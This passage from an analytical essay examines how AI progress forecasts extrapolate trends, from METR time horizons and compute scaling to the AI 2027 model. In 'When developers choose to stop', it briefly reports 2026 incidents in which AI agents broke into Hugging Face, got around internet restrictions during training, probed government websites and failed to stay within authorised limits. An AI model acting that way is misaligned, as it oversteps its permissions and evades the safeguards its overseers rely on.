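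If a horizon h follows a logistic S-curve with ceiling K, it falls short of the exponential it started on by exactly the fraction h/K. At 20 per cent of its ceiling, for example, it is 20 per cent below the exponential. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about half the central estimate to more than twice it. A single measurement that uncertain would not reveal the bend until the horizon was about halfway to its ceiling.

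In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania nevertheless argued that the bend was already visible. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizon estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a November 2025 model with an estimated horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. They found an inflection point, where growth begins to slow, on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between curve and data, was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

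This comparison strongly favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR fits its curve to minimise errors in the horizon's logarithm. If a curve gives GPT-3.5 a horizon of five minutes instead of its actual half a minute, it is ten times too high, but the squared error is only about 20. If it gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 142 minutes instead of 162, the squared error is 400, although the curve is only an eighth too low. The last few models therefore affect the result far more than all the earlier ones. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and that they tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to. They say that a plateau and continued exponential growth are both plausible.

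Ge and colleagues also fitted a second model, which explains why growth might have looked exponential until now. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for reasoning, the technique of training a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can keep rising quickly while one technology after another takes over, and that it flattens once the last one has levelled off. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would do so in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's line until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

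Later models have gone well past both curves. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which is June 2025 for the single S-curve. The best models on either side of that date had horizons of 94 and 138 minutes on METR's original tasks, so the curve's ceiling must be between three and five hours. The paper leaves out Opus 4.5, although METR had published an estimate of nearly five hours for it seven weeks before the paper's date. Opus 4.6 came out the same month as the paper, and even the lower end of its interval is five hours.

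The two-part model allowed longer horizons. Extending METR's seven-month doubling trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of five to six hours in July 2026. The reasoning component can at most double after its inflection point, so if basic ability had levelled off by then, the horizon could reach at most about 11 hours. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours in February, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon is several times that.

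Ge and colleagues could reply that another breakthrough has happened, but that part of their forecast is difficult to test because they did not say in advance what would count as one. They were right that the seven-month exponential was fragile, but it failed because progress was faster than the trend, and the plateau they predicted was even further off.

### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander used this paper as his main example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He agrees that every exponential eventually flattens into an S-curve, or sigmoid, but argues that people tend to predict the flattening will start around the time they make the forecast. United Nations demographers have repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level out, and energy forecasters have repeatedly expected solar power to stop growing, but both trends continued.

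Alexander picked cases in which people predicted too early that a trend would bend. Kahn and Wiener correctly expected population growth to slow, and their reasons were the kind of knowledge Alexander asks for. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can estimate when an epidemic will slow.

For a trend that nobody understands, he proposes Lindy's law as the default: expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that we are probably not looking at a trend right at its beginning or right at its end. If we arrive at a random moment in its life, the share of that life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. It will last at least three more years if its total life is ten years or more, meaning that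 no more than 70 per cent of it is over. The chance of that is 70 per cent. In general,

chance of lasting t more years = T / (T + t)

where T is the trend's age. Setting t to two gives 7/9, or 78 per cent, which matches Alexander's figure of 22 per cent for an end within two years. The chance of lasting another seven years is exactly half.

The formula assumes that we know nothing about the trend except its age, and that we are observing it at a random moment. Neither assumption is quite true of AI. Forecasters know a good deal about the cost of data centres and the supply of chips, and people started studying METR's chart closely because the line had become so steep.

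Another difficulty is that the trend's age depends on how the trend is defined. If it is "AI keeps improving quickly", it is seven years old, and 70 per cent seems a reasonable starting point for the chance that it lasts another three years. But a forecast needs a rate, and the faster rate in METR's data dates only from about 2024. A three-year-old trend has a 3/(3 + 3) = 50 per cent chance of lasting another three years. Forecasters using Lindy's law can therefore reach quite different levels of confidence from the same chart, depending on when they think the current trend began. The law is still a useful reply to someone who expects a plateau next year without giving a reason, because under the formula even a three-year-old trend has a 75 per cent chance of lasting another year.

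### Whose hours, and which tasks?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin rejects the chart on more basic grounds, arguing that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has called the same benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

Witkin argues in part that the tasks are unrealistic, as METR itself says. A computer scores them, nobody else is involved, a single mistake rarely ruins the work, and the environment doesn't change while the model thinks. METR's researchers scored the longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors that make real work harder, and none of the models in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. He also estimates that about a third of the tasks in HCAST,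 the largest of METR's three task sets, have public solutions that models may have seen in training. If newer models have memorised more of these solutions than older ones, the trend would look steeper than it is.

He also criticizes the human sample. METR recruited engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the 2025 paper used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. METR also paid people by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly.

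The pay objection seems weaker than the others, because METR also paid bonuses. On a task that took four hours on average, someone earning $100 an hour would receive an extra $200 for succeeding and another $400 for being the fastest. They would lose only $100 in wages by finishing an hour early.

METR has published general answers to both criticisms. It describes its human testers as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They come to each task without the background knowledge that someone in the job would have, so METR says their times are probably longer than a real expert would need. A two-hour task is closer to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. METR also agrees that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that it does worse when people judge the work as a whole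 than when automatic tests score it. For these reasons, METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. In other fields, it found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons.

These answers mostly concede Witkin's point about the level of the horizon but defend its growth. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. ErnestScribbler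 could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would distort the human times for long tasks more than for short ones and so could change the doubling time too.

Equal steps on the chart may also not be equal steps in ability. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models, and found that difficulty barely rose between two minutes and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If Fithian is right, much of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet required little improvement in ability, and the gains since then represent more progress than the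 doubling times indicate.

None of this reanalysis can show how AI does on work that a computer can't score. OpenAI and Google have begun to measure that inside their own companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeed on 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do at work.

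METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On evaluation design, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But two ratings a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish. Extending the chart to predict when AI will choose its own research directions means assuming that this kind of judgement improves along with coding.

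## Projections that growth in computing power will carry AI forward

While METR extrapolates what AI models can do, other forecasters extrapolate what goes into the models, above all compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run them. Forecasters can count the chips on order and the power stations under construction, whereas they can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. But they have to assume that more compute will keep producing better models and that someone will keep paying for it.

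### Counting orders of magnitude

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Situational Awareness*, in which Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, called it "strikingly plausible" that AI models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He said this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph".

He counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Multiplying the factors means adding the orders. If developers use a hundred times more compute (two orders) and find algorithms that need only a tenth as much (one order), the total is three orders, or a thousandfold increase in "effective compute".

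| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

He used the term "unhobbling" for making better use of trained models, which includes letting them reason step by step, use tools, and work on a problem for longer. He left it off the graph because he couldn't put it on the same scale.

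Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school pupil. He expected the next four years to add about as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the previous four, and therefore to produce another jump of the same size, which would take models to the level of experts.

His best guess, a factor of 100,000, is higher than his trend lines imply. Compute and algorithms were each improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, which together comes to a factor of about 10,000 over four years. A factor of 100,000 requires a training cluster about a thousand times as powerful as GPT-4's by the end of 2027. He called that plausible, but he called only a hundredfold increase very likely.

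The inference from compute to ability is weaker still. Nobody has measured the difference in ability between a preschooler and a high-school pupil, so no trend can show that another five orders of magnitude will produce an equal gain. Aschenbrenner admitted that the comparison was flawed and the error bars large. He also saw a "very real chance" that progress would stall as developers ran out of text to train on.

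His forecasts of inputs have held up well. He expected the largest cluster to need about one gigawatt (GW) of power around 2026. The research group Epoch AI put the largest working AI data centre at 946 megawatts in its September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. He also assumed that world investment in AI would double every year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which he put at about $25 billion a quarter in mid-2024, reached $89 billion two years later, according to Fortune. It therefore grew about 1.9-fold a year.

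He also noted that OpenAI's revenue had doubled in six months, to a rate of $2 billion a year in February 2024. If it kept doubling every six months, the rate would reach about $72 billion by the end of September 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion that month. Six weeks earlier, The Business Times had reported only that it was over $40 billion.

The forecast about ability runs to the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have an automated "research intern" that works under human direction, which is some way short of a researcher.

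### Splitting the trend into drivers

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, took a more careful approach. The compute behind the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, a run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's. The researchers asked what such a run would need and whether anyone could supply it. They looked at four drivers separately and estimated the largest run that each would allow:

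| Driver | Largest run by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 500 to 15,000 |
| Electricity across linked sites | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays inside the cluster | 150,000 to 5 million |

They based their electricity estimate on Llama 3.1, a Meta model trained on 16,000 chips that drew about 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But they expected chips to become four times as efficient, a simpler number format to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, which spreads the energy over more days. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

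They then estimated the power supply. If American data centre capacity grew by 15 per cent a year, it would reach about 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of that and put 80 per cent of its share into one training run, which gives 8 GW. This is only slightly more than the run needs, and a small change in any of these assumptions would remove the margin.

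Chips were the next tightest limit. The run would need nearly 20 million chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, and packaging the processors and producing their memory limited supply more than making the processors did. The estimate for data had by far the widest range, because nobody knows how much a model can learn from images and video, or from training repeatedly on the same text. The last limit comes from the time signals take to pass between chips. Developers can offset these delays by processing more data in parallel, but only up to a point. Even the lowest estimate for this limit is 15 times what the trend requires.

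Epoch AI concluded that the trend could probably continue to 2030, with electricity likely to run short first. Aschenbrenner projected that a 2030 cluster would draw 100 GW, more than a fifth of American electricity production. Part of the gap between their power estimates comes from about a fivefold difference in the number of chips. The rest comes from his assumption that each H100-equivalent would need one kilowatt in 2030, as in 2022, with no improvement in chip efficiency. Anyone who thought his forecast impossible because of its electricity use was partly objecting to that assumption.

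Splitting a trend into drivers doesn't remove the continuity assumption, however. The researchers took their supply figures from the growth forecasts of electricity companies and chip makers, so they still relied on trends, though ones with longer records and known construction times. Owen (2025) updated the analysis in *What will AI look like in 2030?*, adding the cost of investment and changes in algorithms to the list, and judged that developers could overcome each obstacle on current trends.

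### The drivers in 2025 and 2026

Electricity has been less of an obstacle than the study expected. The largest site would have to grow by just under 60 per cent a year to get from 946 megawatts in 2026 to 6 gigawatts in 2030. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an index of its research, reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If training runs also get 20 per cent longer each year, as they had been doing, the computing used in a run can grow almost exactly fourfold a year. But runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who trains for more than a year ends up with outdated methods.

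Chips may now be the tighter limit. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year therefore needs its share of the world's supply to grow 1.6-fold a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their combined use kept growing fourfold a year, they would need the world's entire supply by 2028 or 2029, and after that they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

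The shortage of text has not stopped progress, partly because developers changed what they train on. They now put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and gets a reward for correct answers, so it needs less new text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability and found that every model to set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, the kind trained this way. A forecast that extended the trend in ability just before these models appeared would have been slightly too low.

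Algorithmic progress is the hardest driver to measure. The think tank CFG, in the background to its AI scenarios, estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, close to Aschenbrenner's figure. Ho and colleagues estimate six times, with a range from one (no improvement) to 50. Over four years, a threefold yearly gain multiplies effective compute by 81, and a sixfold gain multiplies it by about 1,300. This uncertainty is larger than the uncertainty about electricity.

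On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms alone are estimated to add about 0.3 units a year, so if training compute stopped growing, ability would keep rising at a little over half its present speed. The true figure is probably lower, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

### Extending the trend until it becomes absurd

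In its 2024 study, Epoch AI examined what developers could build but left open whether they would pay for it. One way to examine a trend in spending is a limit test, in which the forecaster extends the trend until the result is impossible, then works backwards to identify what will stop the trend first.

In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, calculated that if the world economy kept growing by 2 per cent a year, in 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Growth must therefore slow or collapse at some point, or speed up and reach its limits sooner.

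AI spending reaches its limits much faster. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025. Four more years at that rate gives

$725 billion × 1.77^4 ≈ $7.1 trillion in 2030

American output is roughly $32 trillion a year. If it grew by 5 per cent a year, including inflation, it would be about $39 trillion in 2030, and the four companies' spending would have risen from a little over 2 per cent of it to 18 per cent. In 2034 their spending would exceed the country's entire output. The companies also build abroad, so American output isn't a strict limit, but their spending would exceed world output only a couple of years later.

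Even if American output began growing by 10 per cent a year today, this would delay the crossing point by only about eight months. One speaker in Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* expects economists to mock a forecast of growth that fast by 2035.

So the 77 per cent rate has to fall, and our estimate of when depends on the ceiling we choose. Aschenbrenner notes that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each peaked at about 0.4 per cent of American output, which the four companies have already passed. British railway investment in the 1840s averaged about 4 per cent of output a year. At the present growth rate, the companies would pass that level in 2028 and reach 20 per cent, half the share of output that China invests, in 2031.

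Because spending grows so fast, a ceiling five times higher delays the slowdown by only about three years. The limit test can therefore give a fairly good latest date for the slowdown, but not an earliest one, because investors may lose confidence long before the economy runs out of money. For the same reason, we can't infer anything about growth in the next century from Karnofsky's calculation. A critic who uses a limit test to predict a slowdown next year needs separate evidence, such as falling profits or cancelled orders.

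The growth rate can also fall without a fall in spending. If companies spent the same amount every year, they could still add computing power because chips get cheaper. Epoch AI estimated that computing power per dollar doubles every two years, which is growth of about 1.4 times a year. That would be a sharp slowdown after fourfold growth.

Aschenbrenner made this argument about his own forecast, under the heading "this decade or bust". Developers can go from million-dollar to trillion-dollar clusters only once, and the same is true of specialising chips for AI and moving most of the best scientists into the field. He expected effective compute to grow by about ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s, with much slower progress afterwards, so very capable AI might be a long way off if it did not arrive in that time. He expected his trend line to bend in the early 2030s, although people often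 cite him as someone who believed that such trends continue indefinitely.

### Gains that come only once

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects the slowdown sooner. On the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He makes part of his case in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), which is about reinforcement learning.

When developers began using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, it was a tiny part of their training budgets. If it accounts for 1 per cent of the cost of training, a tenfold increase adds only 9 per cent to the bill. Once it accounts for half, another tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. Developers could therefore make several cheap tenfold increases in quick succession, but they can't repeat them as cheaply once its share is large.

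Ord also thinks the returns are poor. From charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, he estimated that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to produce the same gain as giving the model 100 times more compute to think about each answer. Aschenbrenner had counted longer thinking as a large gain that developers had yet to unlock, possibly worth as much as 1,000 times more training compute. He was right that it was coming, but, as Ord points out, it raises the cost of every answer, whereas developers pay for training only once.

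A comment on LessWrong, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, reaches a similar conclusion based on company budgets. It predicts training systems of 2 GW in 2028, whereas the trend from 2022 to 2026 would give 5 GW. A 5 GW system would cost a company at least $50 billion a year, or about twice that including the cost of running its models. Once companies reach that scale, the comment predicts that their training compute will grow not much faster than chips get cheaper.

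Epoch AI has found that running a model has become much cheaper, which counters part of Ord's argument. CFG cites Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, an answer that needs a hundred times as much reasoning as one today would cost the same in about two years. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of compute could do nearly 1.8 times as much work.

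These figures show that longer thinking is becoming affordable, but they don't refute his argument about training budgets. Epoch AI itself reported in May 2026 that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than supply. In a shortage, developers have to choose between serving customers and training the next model. On this evidence, growth in training compute seems likely to slow before 2030, but nobody has shown that the models' improvement will slow by the same proportion.

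### Extrapolating from today's uses

A forecaster can also predict compute correctly and still be wrong about what people will do with it. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an Epoch AI newsletter, Erdil (2025) argues that forecasters usually picture future AI as a better version of present AI. In 2013, for example, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne wrote in an influential economics paper that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in rules. Within a decade, models were doing many tasks that no programmer knew how to write down. The AI researcher Andrew Ng left programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions out of his 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do.

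His main target is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7 per cent over ten years. Acemoglu's reasoning goes roughly like this:

- Language models could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, measured by wages.
- Automating them would pay in about 23 per cent of those cases, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks.
- Automation would cut the cost of those tasks by about 15 per cent, which makes them about 17.6 per cent more productive.

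Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 17.6 per cent gives about 0.8 per cent. Erdil accepts this as a fair estimate for improved versions of today's language models. He objects to the 20 per cent, which is based on a list of possible tasks that stays fixed for ten years. The 23 per cent has a similar problem, since it comes from a study of computer vision and depends on current costs.

He agrees that extrapolation often works better for tasks AI can already do to some extent. For tasks it can't do at all, there is no trend to extend, so he starts from the human brain. He supposes that finding a learning algorithm as good as the brain's would take between the compute developers have used so far and 10^45 operations, his upper limit for the search evolution carried out. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, and developers use a thousand times more compute by 2030, they have up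 to a 20 per cent chance of finding such an algorithm. He halves this to 10 per cent because the model may be wrong, then says the true figure should be significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

His criticism of Acemoglu is more convincing than his own calculation. The calculation avoids assuming that AI's uses will stay the same, but it depends heavily on that even spread of probability, for which there is little evidence. It also assumes that compute will grow a thousandfold.

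New abilities take time to produce results. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the full version of Owen's study, points out that any drug approved through clinical trials by 2030 must already be in development, so AI is unlikely to bring new medicines to market by then, however good it becomes at biology.

### When developers choose to stop

All these estimates concern what developers could do or afford, but in 2026 some developers paused some of their training even though they had the chips and money to continue. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

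In September, an agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions during another training run. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed government websites over the summer, and reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

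The analyses of 2024 did not consider that a company might buy the chips but be unwilling to train on them. Epoch AI did say that its forecast depended on willingness, but it meant willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

So far the effect on the trend is small. When compute grows fourfold a year, a two-week delay leaves a developer about 5 per cent behind schedule, which is too little to see on a logarithmic chart. A year's delay would leave it with a quarter of the expected compute, and the largest training run in 2030 would use 2,500 times as much compute as GPT-4's instead of 10,000 times. These figures assume that the developer never catches up. But builders keep working on data centres during a pause, so a developer that resumes training can use all the capacity added in the meantime, and its next model may be a bigger jump than usual.

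A lasting change would require most of the leading developers to hold back together, or a government to make them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Purchases of compute had not slowed by the autumn. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing between July and September, the quarter of the pauses, and that Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in AI chips as in the quarter before. But companies order these chips many months ahead, so those figures would not yet reflect any decision in September to buy fewer.

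## AI 2027 and forecasts that build in acceleration

The forecasts covered so far mostly extend a trend at a constant rate, and their critics usually expect the trend to slow down. Other forecasters expect it to speed up, because AI models now help to build their successors. Their best-known work is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has an AI that can replace its programmers by March 2027 and builds a superintelligence by the end of that year.

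The scenario's dates come from a model that Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) published alongside it in *Timelines Forecast*. The model starts from METR's time-horizon chart. People had accused the group of relying too much on straight lines, and the group replied in its blog post *Beyond The Last Horizon* that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start".

### From 15 minutes to a date

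Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. It must also be cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5 per cent of its computing budget. They chose these inputs, with 80 per cent intervals in brackets:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
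| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that later doublings get shorter | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that they stay the same | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that they get longer | 10% | 10% |

A year here means 2,000 hours of work. Lifland thought an AI that could do six-month tasks in a real company would be good enough. He raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its testers are not the best engineers. Witkin later included both points among his objections to the chart. The 4.5-month doubling time is a compromise between METR's seven-month doubling time since 2019 and a faster one since 2024, which is based on few models.

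With Lifland's central values, the horizon has to grow from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours. That is a factor of 80,000, or 16.3 doublings, which take 73 months at a steady 4.5 months each. He adds four months to make the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models than they have released. The total is 76 months, which gives August 2031 before two kinds of acceleration bring the date forward.

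The first is that each doubling may take less time than the one before. If the first takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, then

time for n doublings = T × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so that T is four months and r is 0.9. The second doubling takes 3.6 months and the third 3.24. Ten doublings take about 26 months, instead of the 40 they would take at a constant four months each. As n grows, r^n shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into T/(1 − r), which is also 40 months.

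Lifland and Jurkovic also made each doubling 10 per cent shorter than the last, but their first doubling takes 4.5 months. The infinite series of doublings therefore adds up to 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in January 2029. Lifland's 16.3 doublings take 37 months, instead of the 73 they would take at a constant 4.5 months each.

The second kind of acceleration comes from AI's help with research. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more compute. At the start, AI makes work on algorithms about 1.1 times as fast. Lifland's central guess is that this will rise to 8.5 times by the time a superhuman coder arrives. The model raises the speed gradually from the first value to the second, while compute grows at its usual pace. With the central values, this roughly halves the wait. The 76 months become 40, which gives August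 2028. The version with shrinking doublings takes 21 months, which gives January 2027.

The published model drew thousands of random combinations of values from the ranges in the table. Lifland's median was August 2027, between those two dates, with an 80 per cent interval from October 2025 to 2039.

Every version of the model includes some acceleration, even the one labelled "exponential". Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed no catastrophe, no serious supply chain disruption, and no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves.

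AI 2027 also used a second method, which Lifland trusted more. It starts from the date when AI matches the best human scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, and adds time for each remaining gap, such as handling very large programs or working without automatic feedback. This gave Lifland a median of December 2028, while professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch got 2032. After allowing for things that neither method covers, Lifland's overall median was 2030. Lifland and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely single year but thought a later date more likely than not.

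### Which assumption moves the date

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs a forecast depends on. The forecaster changes one input, holds the others fixed, and records how far the result moves, then changes the functional form and varies the same inputs again. The table does this for Lifland's central values, before any adjustment for cost or for AI's help with research.

| Change | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
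|---|---|---|
| None | 73 months | 37 months |
| Start at 30 minutes | 69 months | 36 months |
| Required horizon of 1 month | 42 months | 28 months |
| Required horizon of 1,200 years | 104 months | 41 months |
| First doubling takes 2.5 months | 41 months | 21 months |
| First doubling takes 9 months | 147 months | 74 months |

Switching from steady to accelerating doublings moves the forecast three years earlier. To get the same date with steady doublings, Lifland would have to set either the doubling time or the required horizon near or beyond the edge of his range.

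The curve also affects how much the other inputs matter. If every doubling takes the same time, requiring a horizon of 1,200 years instead of one month delays the superhuman coder's arrival by more than five years. If each doubling is faster than the last, the delay is only 13 months, because the final doublings take about two weeks each. Someone who tested only the second version would conclude that the required horizon hardly matters.

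The wait also depends heavily on the rate of shrinkage. It is 51 months at 5 per cent per doubling and 28 months at 15 per cent. The first version of the model fixed this rate at 10 per cent, with no range.

Measurements can't yet show which curve is right. By September 2026, 17 months after the start, a constant doubling time gives an 80 per cent horizon of 3.4 hours and a shrinking one gives 5.7 hours. METR's interval for a single model is often wider than the gap between them. By April 2027 the two curves will differ by nearly a factor of four, which METR could probably detect if it still had enough long tasks.

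Lifland ran his own sensitivity analysis in May 2025, after Peter Johnson, an outside reader, suggested improvements. The biggest change was to the model of research. Each doubling of research effort now produces the same amount of progress, so extra effort brings diminishing returns. This change alone moved the median 13 months later. Making the horizon's doubling time more likely to start shrinking at longer horizons added five months, and putting a range around the rate of shrinkage added one. All the changes together moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029. The date was therefore most sensitive to how AI's help turns into progress, which METR's chart does not measure.

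### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. The AI Futures Project answered at length late that year in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

titotal's best-known objection is that the shrinking-doublings curve reaches infinity on a date that has nothing to do with how good AI is today. If today's horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, AI would need about 36 more doublings to become a superhuman coder. With steady doublings, those would take more than 13 years. With shrinking doublings, they would add only eight months.

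The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. In its view, doublings get easier because AI becomes more capable, so a much weaker AI would take much longer to double its horizon. On the same curve, an AI with a horizon of one millisecond would need three years for its first doubling and about 26 years to reach 15 minutes. This answers the objection, and it also shows that a sensitivity analysis can end up testing a scenario nobody believes in if it changes only one of two linked inputs.

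But it doesn't show that doublings get shorter at all. The group's main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because METR measures a task by how long it takes people. METR's researchers had made the same point. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth must eventually become faster than exponential. The group also argues that long tasks depend on the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two.

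A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a superhuman AI needs only a longer time horizon than one person could manage in a lifetime, which is still finite. A 40-year career is 80,000 hours of work, and steady doublings every 4.5 months would reach that horizon in early 2032. Even if the group is right that the horizon becomes infinite, its argument doesn't establish when growth starts to outpace a steady exponential. The group concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, though it thinks this unlikely.

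Lifland tried to estimate the bend from his own experience of programming, without first checking what his answers would imply. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7 per cent less effort than the last. Comparing weeks with years implied 30 per cent. If the rate applied from the start, the horizon would become infinite in 64 months at 7 per cent and in 15 months at 30 per cent. Using this curve instead of a constant rate of growth means assuming a constant rate of shrinkage, for which there is even less evidence. The group's later model uses a median of 8 per cent.

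Others disagree about whether there is any such acceleration. *The practical value of flawed models* describes trying out the simulation with the probability of acceleration set to about zero. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that growth in 50 per cent horizons is already much faster than exponential.

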